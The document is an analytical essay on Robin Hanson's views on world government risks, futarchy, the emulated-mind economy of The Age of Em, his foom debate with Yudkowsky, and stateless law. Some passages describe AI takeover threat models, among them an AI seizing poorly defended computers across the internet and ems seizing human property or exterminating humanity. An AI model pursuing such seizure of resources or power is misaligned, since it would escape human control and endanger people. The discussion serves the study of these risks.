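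In these examples, the systems that rot are mostly single units, while the ones that renew themselves are populations of units. Every program decays, but the software industry improves because people can replace old programs with better ones. Countries can replace one another in the same way, but a world government would have no rival to overtake it, as Caplan also warned.

This doesn't settle which group a world government belongs to. If it only prevented wars and watched for new diseases, countries could still compete in everything else, much as firms compete under a shared set of laws. Hanson ends by asking whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough, but does not answer. One of his readers suggested a central body that handles planet-wide threats, guarantees human rights and leaves nearly everything else to smaller governments. That is close to the minimal singleton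 Bostrom had in mind. The software example gives a reason to doubt that such a body would stay minimal, since many programs start out modular but become less so through a long series of changes that each seemed sensible. An authority in charge of pandemics, for example, would soon find reasons to regulate travel, farming and laboratories.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than others. Animals age partly because natural selection does little to remove defects that appear after they have reproduced, and governments have no equivalent process. The research on firms that Hanson cites found that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, so an old firm may be sluggish without being more likely to die than a young one. The history of states is the best test of the analogy.

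### Do states become more fragile with age?

In December 2023 Hanson added a link to a new study that supports him, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. If age made no difference, a state would be as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth.

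The researchers applied the method to 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, from a database called MOROS, and to 291 political units from another database, Seshat. In both, the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The researchers wrote in a BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because of succession disputes. Where historians disagreed about when a state began or ended, they used both the earliest and the latest dates.

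A state's risk of collapse levels off as it ages, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100.

An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. The newer sample is much larger, but Luke Kemp, a co-author who built MOROS, explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that a state can "end" without collapsing. Rome's change from a republic to an empire counts as an ending, even though Rome remained a great power for centuries afterward. So does a coup that put a new dynasty in charge of China. Some of the endings may therefore be the kind of renewal that Hanson thinks a rotting system needs, and Kemp hopes to separate these from true collapses in future work.

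Premodern states also had neighbors. If they ended mainly because younger rivals conquered them, a world government would not end that way, however badly it decayed. But a lack of rivals doesn't seem to have made states last much longer. *Cliopatria*, a historical database of the world's political units, includes nearly 700 large ones from the past 5,400 years. Most of these, including the very largest, lasted only a few centuries. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of the Old World in which about 30 percent of states fall to internal crises and rivals annex the rest. The crises occur when the population outgrows the number of elite positions. The largest empires in the model have few rivals able to invade them, and all of them fall to internal crises. The modeler built this mechanism into every state, and all the states are agrarian,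 so the model shows how a state without rivals could fall but is poor evidence that a modern one would.

*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve to the way the territory of many empires grows, peaks and shrinks. The curve is a useful description of empires that declined, but we cannot infer from it whether a government that already held the whole Earth would decline too.

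How much harm a world government's rot would do depends on what comes afterward. In October 2026 Hanson wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilizations may "keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find a way to adapt without mass death and fragmentation. On that view, rot would cause a terrible period but not extinction, and the fall of a world government might be welcome if it had become oppressive. Rot would be an existential risk only if the survivors could not rebuild, or if the government was too rigid to respond to some other danger that then wiped out humanity.

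### Collective suicide

The second failure would leave no survivors to rebuild. Hanson describes it in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, a post from 2018, the same year he replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He begins with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, this person must go about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. Hanson suggests that most people manage this because the mind has many parts, and a majority of them is rarely suicidal at the same time.

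Hanson uses "suicide" to include any error that has the same result. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general orders a nuclear attack because he believes the Soviets have put fluoride in the water to poison people's "bodily fluids." He does not want to end the world, but he cannot be reasoned with and has the means to end it. A world government could make a similar mistake for all of humanity.

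The arithmetic is simple. If the chance of a fatal turn is *p* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of surviving *n* periods is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of one in a thousand per period, the chance of surviving 1,000 periods is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With a risk of one in a hundred, it is about one in 23,000. To have a 90 percent chance, the government would have to keep the risk to roughly one in 9,500. Hanson is thinking about much longer periods than this. If the mood of a universal government changed every second, he writes, it would need about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. (The exact number of seconds is about 3 × 10¹⁹.)

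Separate countries can also make fatal mistakes, so this calculation alone is no argument against world government. Hanson's argument also depends on his claim that in a sufficiently decentralized world, when one power destroys itself, others tend to take over its place and resources. Suppose there are *k* separate powers, each with the same risk *p* per period of destroying itself, but not the others. Humanity then dies out only if they all fail in the same period, which has a probability of pᵏ if their failures are independent. With five powers and a risk of one in a thousand for each, that is one in a million billion.

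If any one of the powers can destroy everybody, having more powers raises the risk instead. The chance that at least one of them takes a fatal turn is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to *k* times *p* when the risk is small. Five powers are then nearly five times as dangerous as one. The same reasoning is behind Bostrom's "easy nukes," where *k* is the number of people who can make a bomb.

The table shows how much difference this makes over 1,000 periods when each power has a risk of one in a thousand per period.

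| Arrangement | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| One world government | 37% |
| Five powers, each destroys only itself, and others replace it at once | almost 100% |
| Five powers, each destroys only itself, and nobody replaces it | 90% |
| Five powers, any of which can destroy everyone | 0.7% |

Most real dangers probably fall between these cases. Suppose a fraction *q* of self-destructive turns spread to the whole world. The total risk per period is then about *k* × *p* × *q*, compared with *p* for a single government, so dividing power makes humanity safer only if *q* is less than 1/*k*. With five powers, that limit is one in five. If a world government were half as likely as a separate country to take such a turn, the limit would drop to one in ten.

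Many past disasters stayed contained. In the 1850s many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved, but a minority refused to take part and the delusion did not spread to other peoples. Mao's famine killed tens of millions in China but had little effect on other countries. A large nuclear war or an engineered plague would be much harder to contain. Hanson's own example of two nuclear powers that deter each other shows the problem, because he says the danger grows with the number of people who can "push the button." One of the post's readers concluded that a world government might help by reducing the number of governments with such weapons.

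The same reader pointed out that most mass suicides happened when a community had lost a battle and preferred death to capture. A world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to, although the losing side in a civil war might still be willing to kill everyone along with itself. Another commenter asked why a world government would build a button that could destroy the world, since countries built theirs to deter one another. Someone else answered that a world government would disarm the countries but would have to arm its own enforcers, and that killing every person takes the kind of detailed monitoring and control that only a government has. These objections are reasons to think *p* would differ between a world government and a country, but nobody knows which would be higher.

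Readers also objected to treating each period as an independent chance of disaster. Governments have deliberately built-in inertia. In the United States, for example, a new mood has to last through several elections before it controls Congress. Opinions usually drift and then return toward the middle, so a government designed to act slowly might face far fewer chances of disaster than the number of passing moods suggests. One commenter made a rough estimate by assuming that a world government's yearly risk of destroying itself equals an individual's risk of suicide, about 13 in 100,000. It would then have a 98.7 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

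Even a slow government will eventually fail if its yearly risk never falls below some fixed level. But if the risk keeps falling fast enough, the government is likely to survive forever. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after that. The risks then add up to about 2 percent, so the chance of never having a fatal failure is about 98 percent. Hanson gives no reason why a world government could not learn to reduce its risk like this, though he could fairly reply that nobody has shown that it would.

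Hanson still calls collective suicide his tentative best guess for the largest "future filter." The term comes from his explanation of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. He argues that something must stop nearly all of them from spreading through space, and that part of this obstacle may still lie ahead of us. For world government to be that obstacle, nearly every civilization would have to unite and then destroy itself before any of its members settled somewhere out of reach. The lack of visible aliens fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with life being extremely rare.

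### Competent rule with the wrong goals

Hanson used to take some comfort in expecting that a world government would be bad at its job. Existing forms of government seem to become less competent and accountable as they get larger, so he expected that a world government formed in the near future would meet heavy resistance and soon fall apart. But he has spent much of his career promoting a form of government that might work much better.

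Hanson proposes a form of government called futarchy, which uses betting markets to choose policies. As he explains in *Futarchy*, voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare, which could include health, leisure and the environment as well as income. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

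Suppose a country scores its welfare on an index and is considering a new tax. Traders bet on the future value of the index in two markets, one for if the country adopts the tax and one for if it does not. After the decision, the market for the rejected option cancels its bets and returns the money. If prices imply an index of 104 with the tax and 101 without it, the tax becomes law.

Hanson proposed using betting markets to guide policy because he thinks governments often adopt harmful policies that well-informed people could have warned them about. Putting experts in charge would not help, since they might serve themselves. In a market, people lose money when they are wrong and make money when they are right, so those who know little have a reason to stay out. He points out that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, and that betting markets inside Hewlett-Packard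 beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. His longer paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through 33 design problems.

In *Futarchy Futurism*, written about 25 years after he invented futarchy, Hanson imagined it becoming as common as cost accounting. Organizations could grow larger because they would be easier to run well, and countries might form bigger alliances or even a world government. He hoped that a world futarchy with a widely shared long-term goal could keep civilization from collapsing. A commenter added that futarchy would favor large organizations anyway, because big decisions attract more traders and therefore better advice.

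A year later, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson said he had missed the most worrying possibility. If people told a world futarchy to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy in the meantime, it might become very good at preventing rivals. That would give it a reason to prevent independent space colonies, since they would be potential rivals. Meanwhile, the population might shrink comfortably toward extinction through what he calls cultural drift, in which a society's values change in ways that make it less able to sustain itself.

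The goal in this example is slightly odd, because a government that aims to last has a strong reason to care whether its people die out. The scenario is more plausible if the residents' comfort counts for more than the government's survival, or if the official measure covers only the next few decades. Either mistake would be easy to make, because voters might choose a measure of their own happiness and assume that later generations would take care of themselves.

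The markets might also be less competent than Hanson fears. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that such markets pick policies that are correlated with high welfare, which don't always cause it. If a country would build an expensive palace only during a boom, traders might expect higher welfare if it built one, even though the palace itself would make people poorer. Hanson and other supporters accept that this is a problem. Hanson also says futarchy is better at stopping a few large mistakes than a gradual decline made up of many small decisions, so it should do more to prevent collective suicide than rot.

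Promoting good government is therefore much safer when there are many countries. A world futarchy with a badly chosen goal would have no other countries to learn from, and the better it worked, the harder it would be for dissenters to replace it. One commenter on Hanson's post noticed that this resembles the fear of a powerful AI with the wrong goals, which usually worries Hanson much less.

Hanson thinks countries can lose much of their independence without handing over any formal power, even though a formal world government may be a distant prospect. Another commenter argued that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union have all been getting weaker.

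### Countries that all do the same thing

In *The World Forager Elite*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, Hanson asks why so many countries regulate technology in similar ways. If American rules held back nuclear power and new kinds of aircraft, some other country should have been eager to take the lead. He notes that most countries also copied the American decision to put the radio spectrum under government control. Many people expected China to break with the rest of the world on human cloning, but it did not. Early in 2020, public health authorities almost everywhere changed their plans for the new virus within weeks and adopted lockdowns and masks.

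Hanson's explanation is that influential people around the world talk to one another, reach a consensus, and press officials to follow it. He compares them to a band of foragers, who settle a dispute by gossiping until everyone agrees. Officials will get little blame if they follow the consensus and fail, but may lose their careers if they try something different and fail. As a result, policy varies far more from decade to decade than from country to country, without anyone having to give orders.

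Some of this agreement among regulators may have more ordinary explanations. Regulators may copy a rule because it works, and disasters such as plane crashes create pressure for similar rules everywhere. Hanson himself mentions that nuclear powers had reasons to discourage others from building reactors, and that the first countries to use a technology often set the standards for later adopters. But he doubts that the common policies are obviously the best ones, and considers it significant that authorities changed course together without strong new evidence.

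National policies have also converged less than Hanson suggests. France has drawn most of its electricity from nuclear plants for decades. Sweden kept much of its economy and most of its schools for younger children open in the spring of 2020. Britain began a trial in 2021 that deliberately infected volunteers, although he complained that countries everywhere had rejected such trials.

Still, even partial convergence weakens the case for relying on separate countries. The contained version of the suicide calculation produced a tiny risk because it assumed that the five powers would make their mistakes independently. If one in a hundred fatal mistakes came from a fashion that all five shared, the risk of losing everyone would rise from one in a million billion to about one in 100,000 per period, or about 1 percent over 1,000 periods. Shared fashions also make exit less useful, because people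 who move abroad to escape a policy may find the same one there.

Rot seems the most likely danger of informal convergence, because countries that all follow the same policy cannot learn from one another's experiments. Such convergence would also not bring the main benefit Bostrom wants from global governance. Officials who fear criticism from their peers may all ban the same medical trial, but that fear has not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

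## Hanson's competitive economy of emulated minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes what an advanced world might look like if nobody governed all of it. Its economy is run by emulations, or "ems," which are working software copies of particular human brains. Ems belong to rival clans, firms and cities, none of which can overrule the rest, so the world is multipolar in Bostrom's sense. Jim Rutt, who interviewed Hanson on The Jim Rutt Show, thought the book was probably the richest picture of the future he had read, though he doubted its main assumption.

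### What Hanson assumes

To make an em, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a computer model of how its cells signal each other. The em would have the original person's memories, skills and habits. With artificial eyes, ears and hands, it could do the same job. Making ems would require better scans, good models of brain cells, and cheaper computers.

Hanson assumes that people can copy ems cheaply and make them think faster by paying for more hardware. He also assumes that nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems therefore stay recognizably human, so he can apply to them what economists and psychologists know about people. Finally, he assumes that ems arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, which leaves plenty of work for ems to do.

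For everything else, Hanson relies on standard academic theories. He usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, either because that seems likely or because it keeps the analysis simple. Because he mostly assumes a world without a strong central authority and then asks what it would be like, the book is weak evidence that such a world will come about.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

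Good programmers are well paid today partly because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train another one. Copying an emulated programmer would require only a blank computer.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a programmer earns $100,000 a year and that an em costs $2,000 a year to run. Whoever runs the first em programmer makes $98,000 a year from it and has every reason to run a second. Each additional programmer is worth a little less to employers, because the most valuable projects already have one. If the value of one more programmer halves whenever their number quadruples, then the wage with N programmers, starting from N₀, is:

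wage = $100,000 × (N / N₀)^(−1/2)

The wage falls to $2,000 when there are 2,500 (50²) times as many programmers. Copying then stops because one more copy would lose money. Each programmer earns a fiftieth of the old wage, but employers pay fifty times as much in total. Hanson likewise expects a larger share of the world's income to go to wages.

Bill Woolsey, one of Caplan's readers on Econlib, asked why anyone would want so many ems. Human populations used to grow until wages were barely enough to live on because people wanted sex and had no reliable birth control, and neither applies to software. But the number of ems can grow without anyone wanting a large population, as long as each new copy earns slightly more than it costs.

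Wages could stay high if all ems were copies of one person, because the copies could agree to limit their numbers. Hanson thinks 1,000 competing originals and 1,000 useful tweaks would be enough to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em, which in the example means no more than $8,000 a year. He points out that most people before the industrial era also lived near subsistence. Poor ems would work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience, but they need not feel hunger or sickness, and beautiful virtual surroundings would cost very little.

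Hanson says that strong global coordination could keep wages up by limiting copying, but that it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A limit in a single country would achieve little, since employers could run their copies elsewhere. Bostrom wants global governance to solve this kind of problem, but here the result of leaving it unsolved is poverty among ems, which Hanson does not regard as a catastrophe.

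### An economy that doubles every month

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson's working estimate is that the em economy would double every month. At that rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He expects such fast growth mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as machines, so the time it takes to raise children would no longer limit growth.

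Hanson arrives at the one-month figure in two ways, both of which Caplan quotes in his review. Existing 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times longer, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also extrapolates from earlier accelerations in growth. Growth sped up more than fifty-fold when people took up farming, and again with industry. Another fifty-fold jump would shorten the doubling time from fifteen years to about three and a half months. A doubling time of one month requires a 180-fold jump, so the historical pattern supports very fast growth better than it supports that figure.

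A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human and would experience roughly a century between doublings of the economy. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two in calendar time. He says little about what would follow it.

### Clans and cities

If employers can copy anyone, they will mostly copy the best. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. Other ems would know each clan by a single name, such as "John," and would have a good idea of how any John behaves. Members would trust one another more than relatives do today, so clans would borrow money, negotiate wages and take part in politics as groups.

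"Spurs" would do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes for a task lasting perhaps an hour, after which the copy ends or retires. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember something rather than as a death. After a few centuries of experience, an em's mind would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. It could then retire and run at a slow speed, which costs very little.

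Ems would crowd into a few enormous cities because fast minds notice small delays. A signal moving at the speed of light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel fifteen kilometers and back. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like a tenth of a second, about the longest delay that still allows natural conversation. Travel between cities would seem very slow and space travel would be almost unbearable, so ems would compete mainly on Earth.

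These cities would resemble independent states. Hanson expects competition to push them toward better institutions, including betting markets that advise governments, as in futarchy. But he expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than they are now, since a ruler could think faster than everyone else and give sensitive posts to copies of himself. He thinks concentrating ems in big cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. A multipolar world of this kind could still produce a local tyranny or a very destructive war.

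### Why Hanson expects no sudden takeover

Hanson's confidence that no single project will take over the world goes back to a debate in late 2008 with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky feared that one AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody could stop it, which became known as "foom." *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are very good at improving one another and keeps them secret until it can undersell everybody in most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who realized in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team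 broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool requires a few key insights and thousands of small improvements, and that the improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor can get ahead. Leads grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when competitors buy from one another, share standards and learn one another's secrets. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while many more rivals survived the rise of the first farming and industrial societies. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much harder to keep secret.

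Yudkowsky accepted these factors but thought Hanson had left out the most important one, which he called recursivity: how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He argued that an AI that redesigned itself would be better at the next redesign, whereas a better mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers more intelligent. Yudkowsky also warned that one AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

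Recursive improvement can widen a leader's advantage. Suppose one project is twice as capable as another. If both improve by 10 percent a year, the leader stays twice as capable. But suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, so the leader starts at 20 percent a year and the follower at 10 percent, and both rates keep rising. After four years, the leader is about six times as capable. Copying limits this advantage, since a follower who learns everything the leader knew a month ago is never more than a month behind. Yudkowsky expected recursive improvement to outweigh copying, while Hanson expected the opposite.

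Hanson's own growth estimate makes his position harder to defend. When Caplan objected that regulations would prevent such rapid growth, Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world. If a city started with 1 percent of world output and doubled its output every month while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would out-produce the rest of the world combined in less than seven months. A second city that started at the same size but began doubling three months later would remain one-eighth as large as the first for as long as both kept doubling.

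The number of cities that could start at about the same time depends on which technology is ready last. If cheap computers come last, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If models of brain cells come last, a small group might succeed before anyone else expects it. This may be one reason he recommends speeding up research on cell models. It also means his multipolar outcome depends partly on luck.

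### What has happened since

Hanson has remained very skeptical of a sudden takeover, though he never gave it a probability of zero. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that innovation mostly consists of many small steps. As evidence, he said that citations are not concentrated in a few papers in any academic field, and that locomotives improved fairly smoothly. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was an unusually large step, but thought computing had seen similar ones before.

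He also argued that it was too early to work on controlling AI. People usually learn to control a thing by studying examples of it, and Hanson (2022) wrote in *Foom update* that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars. In 2023 he told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world was below 1 percent. He compared AI to large firms, which are already more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, but do so slowly and in competition with others. In a July 2024 debate, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, he still put the risk of doom from AI below 1 percent, while Shapira put it at around 50 percent.

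His timing now looks badly wrong. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own branch of AI had come in twenty years, and most said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole journey would take two to four centuries. By 2026 general-purpose AI systems were writing software and solving research problems in mathematics, while nobody was close to emulating a human brain. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites soaring revenue and early signs that AI may be starting to build itself as evidence of rapid progress, though it notes that AI still struggles to run a business. The book requires ems to arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, which is now very unlikely.

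On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that emulated minds (ems) would not have to beat other software at everything. If they were best at a substantial share of jobs, something like his scenario could still happen within those jobs. Rutt doubted that anyone would bother making ems if software became generally intelligent first.

The wage mechanism, however, does not depend on brain scans. Any program that can do a person's job could drive that job's wage down to the cost of running another copy. Hanson's predictions about clans, marriage and religion would not carry over to other kinds of software, because they depend on the workers having human minds.

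The evidence on sudden takeover is more mixed. Hanson told Hanania that a single organization is normally a small part of the world and affects it only modestly. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800 percent, and that Anthropic's then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. Hardly any company of that size had ever grown so fast. But no company could keep tripling its revenue every quarter for long, since at that rate $10 billion would exceed $60 trillion within two years. The simultaneous growth of two rivals also fits Hanson's view that methods spread. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on AI doing most of the work of improving AI, so the years before that happens are weak evidence for or against it.

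Economists disagree about how full automation would affect growth. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports a warning by Anton Korinek, who leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, expects slower change because he sees the economy as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If machines instantly do 90 of the 100 hours of work that a product requires, output can rise tenfold, but the remaining 10 hours prevent it from rising further. Jones thinks growth might eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. That would be remarkable for a country whose income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for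 150 years, but much slower than doubling every month.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan had made a similar argument about bottlenecks ten years earlier in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, where he called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim." He argued that zoning rules alone might prevent it, as might shortages of natural resources or a few crucial tasks that ems did badly and humans had to do at human speed. Hanson replied that similar obstacles must have delayed farming and industry, but that people eventually overcame them. Caplan answered that growth this fast would run into new obstacles at an accelerating rate. He thought there might be a 1 percent chance of ems within a century. Even if they came, he thought one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling.

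Caplan is right that two earlier accelerations are weak evidence for a third. But he is far too confident in putting the odds at one in a million, because nobody has observed an economy that could manufacture its workers.

Their other main disagreement is about which workers would win in a competitive market. Caplan asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He expected most ems to be, in effect, slaves.

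In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replied that owners have relied on pain mainly for simple, easily supervised physical work, such as picking cotton or rowing a galley. Slaves in skilled jobs often had more freedom and could keep some of what they earned. Since most em jobs would be complex, he thought debt would usually serve an owner better than slavery. The em would owe a fixed sum or a share of its income but could otherwise choose where to work.

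The history is less reassuring than Hanson suggested. He wrote that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the American South, but in the 1860 census nearly a third of the people in the slave states were slaves. Bradley Hansen complained in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of Hanson's statements about slavery were wrong.

Caplan's best counterexample is the Soviet nuclear program, whose scientists did highly creative work although they feared execution if they failed. He argued that most research on motivation barely applies to such cases because it deals with workers who are free to quit. But one successful program doesn't show that terror was the reason for its success, and American scientists had already built a bomb without that threat.

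After reading Hanson's post on slavery, Caplan explained his reasoning more fully. He argued that most humans would feel little sympathy for software, and that humans would initially decide which brains to copy. An owner normally cannot tell whether a slave is lazy or unable to do better. With ems, the owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they achieve, and demand the same of every other copy.

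Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the incentive to enslave ems. In the earlier example, slavery would be very tempting at first, when an em worth $100,000 a year costs only $2,000 to run. Once copying has pushed the market wage down to $2,200, an owner gains only $200 a year by paying nothing beyond the running costs. The cost of guards would reduce that gain, and it would disappear if fear made the em even 10 percent less productive. The danger is therefore greatest at the start, while lawmakers are still deciding what rights ems have. But Hanson expects the first ems to be highly paid volunteers from a world that forbids slavery, because the first scans would destroy the original brain and few people would agree to that if they expected to wake up as slaves. This protection would be much weaker if a government could force people to be scanned.

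Hanson challenged Caplan to check the claims on a few random pages. Caplan judged about 80 percent of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside the entries he considered misreadings or quibbles and counted 12 disagreements out of 19. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, and Hanson asked him to name any top workers who are like robots.

Hanson had expected this sort of fear from people outside economics, but he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he was surprised to find a libertarian colleague who thought competition would turn everyone into docile slaves unless moral feeling prevented it. Caplan, in *Robin's Turing Test*, did not think free markets were safe on their own. He believed that sympathy between humans makes markets humane, and that people would treat ems roughly as they treat characters in a video game. He thought this would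 do no harm, because he doubted that software can feel anything.

### What Hanson predicts and what he defends

Hanson presents the book mainly as a forecast of what would happen if ems became cheap, and he told Caplan that it was not his job to make readers like the result. But he also partly defends it, writing that the em world does well by utilitarian standards because it would contain a huge number of creatures who find their lives worth living. He asks readers to consider that world from the ems' point of view before disowning them as descendants. Caplan complained that Hanson keeps recommending the scenario but, when challenged, says he is only describing it. The objection is fair, although it doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct. The larger dispute over whether competition would destroy what people value does not depend on ems.

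Ordinary humans would lose the ability to earn a living by working. But they would own most of the economy at first, and Hanson expects their total wealth to rise quickly even as their share of the economy falls. If the economy grew 4,000-fold and the human share fell from 100 to 10 percent, humans would still be 400 times richer as a group. This would not help people who own nothing except their ability to work, so Hanson advises readers to put their savings into other assets. He compares humans in this world to retirees, who no longer work but whom younger people rarely kill or rob.

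Caplan doubted that this would protect anyone for long. Ems live through so many generations in one human year that even a 0.5 percent chance per generation of seizing human property would add up to about 40 percent over the year. This assumes about 100 generations a year, each lasting ten years of em experience. If a generation lasted a century, roughly an em's working life, there would be only ten a year and the risk would be about 5 percent. Caplan thought ems bred for docility would pose no such threat, so in his view humans would be safe only if Hanson was wrong about what ems are like.

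Caplan (2016) reported after a public debate that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent, though Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. That limit is still higher than the 25 percent risk of lasting tyranny that Caplan gave for a world with only one country. The two numbers are guesses about very different events, but by Hanson's own estimate a competitive world without a singleton could be extremely dangerous for the people now alive. If ems did exterminate humanity, they would at least be our descendants if they are conscious, as Hanson supposes, but if Caplan is right that they are not, nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth they produced.

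## Law and liability without a central authority

Humans living among ems would depend on law to protect their savings, and Hanson thinks it could do so even with no central ruler to enforce it. Since the 1990s he has proposed several ways to settle disputes and deter harm with little or no help from a state, and in 2023 he applied some of these ideas to AI. His simplest proposal is a form of private law, in which people choose by contract the agencies and arbitrators that make and enforce the rules.

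### One dispute under private law

Hanson (1996), in *Minimal Private Law*, describes a scheme in which each person may name a "law agent," either a person or an organization. The agents agree in advance on who will arbitrate disputes between their clients. They can do this in pairs or by joining coalitions that name default arbitrators for disputes with other coalitions.

Suppose a fire in Ben's workshop spreads to Ana's warehouse and does $50,000 of damage. Ana's and Ben's agents agreed years ago on an arbitrator for such cases. The arbitrator hears both sides and orders Ben to pay $40,000. If Ben refuses, no police officer comes to collect the money, but people who respect arbitrators' rulings stop dealing with him and with anyone who still does. If Ben loses $3,000 a month in business as a result, his losses will exceed what he owed within 14 months.

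Ana may suspect that Birch bribed Carter. Because there is no higher court, she then has a second dispute, this time with Carter, which goes to an arbitrator their agents have agreed on. If that arbitrator also seems corrupt, she can begin a third. No rule limits the number of disputes, but each one costs money, and an arbitrator with a bad reputation will lose business.

Under this system, law applies between two people only if they have an arbitrator in common. People who use the system need to agree on how to identify someone's agent or arbitrator, and on how strongly to shun people who ignore a ruling or won't join in the shunning. They don't have to agree on what counts as theft or negligence.

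Shunning only hurts people who want to keep dealing with others. It gives Ben a good reason to pay, but it would not deter the few people willing to destroy civilization, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual."

### Medieval Iceland

The economist David Friedman has long argued that societies can produce law without a state. He collected historical examples in *Legal Systems Very Different From Ours*, which the blog Slate Star Codex describes at length in its *Book Review*. According to Bell's *Privately Produced Law*, Friedman's favorite example is medieval Iceland. From its settlement around 870 until 1264, when the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king, Iceland had courts and a legislature but no king or police. Its only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no executive power.

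If one farmer killed another, the dead man's relatives took the killer to court themselves. The court set a sum for the killer to pay them, and if he paid, the matter was over. If he refused, the court could declare him an outlaw, and anyone could then legally kill him and take his property. A poor family might be too weak to pursue its claim, so the law let the family give or sell the claim to someone stronger, who stood to gain the money and a reputation for winning. If the outlaw's friends fought to protect him, every injury they caused led to another lawsuit, and every fine they refused to pay brought more people into the coalition against them.

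Friedman uses a scene from *Njal's Saga* to illustrate how firmly people expected to pay for killings. Two factions are about to fight in the middle of the court, and one leader asks a neutral man what he will do if fighting starts. The man promises to help the leader's side if it is losing and, if it is winning, to stop the battle before that side kills more men than it can afford to pay for.

The system was weakest against someone rich enough to hire an army. The Slate Star Codex review describes a hypothetical billionaire outlaw who hires bodyguards, who then become outlaws themselves and hire mercenaries, until half the country is outside the law. It adds that a modern police force could in principle fail the same way, if enough officers took bribes and protected one another. In both cases, people obey because they expect most others to side with the law. Friedman thinks this worked in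 Iceland for about two centuries, while many chieftains shared power, and broke down in the thirteenth century partly because power became concentrated.

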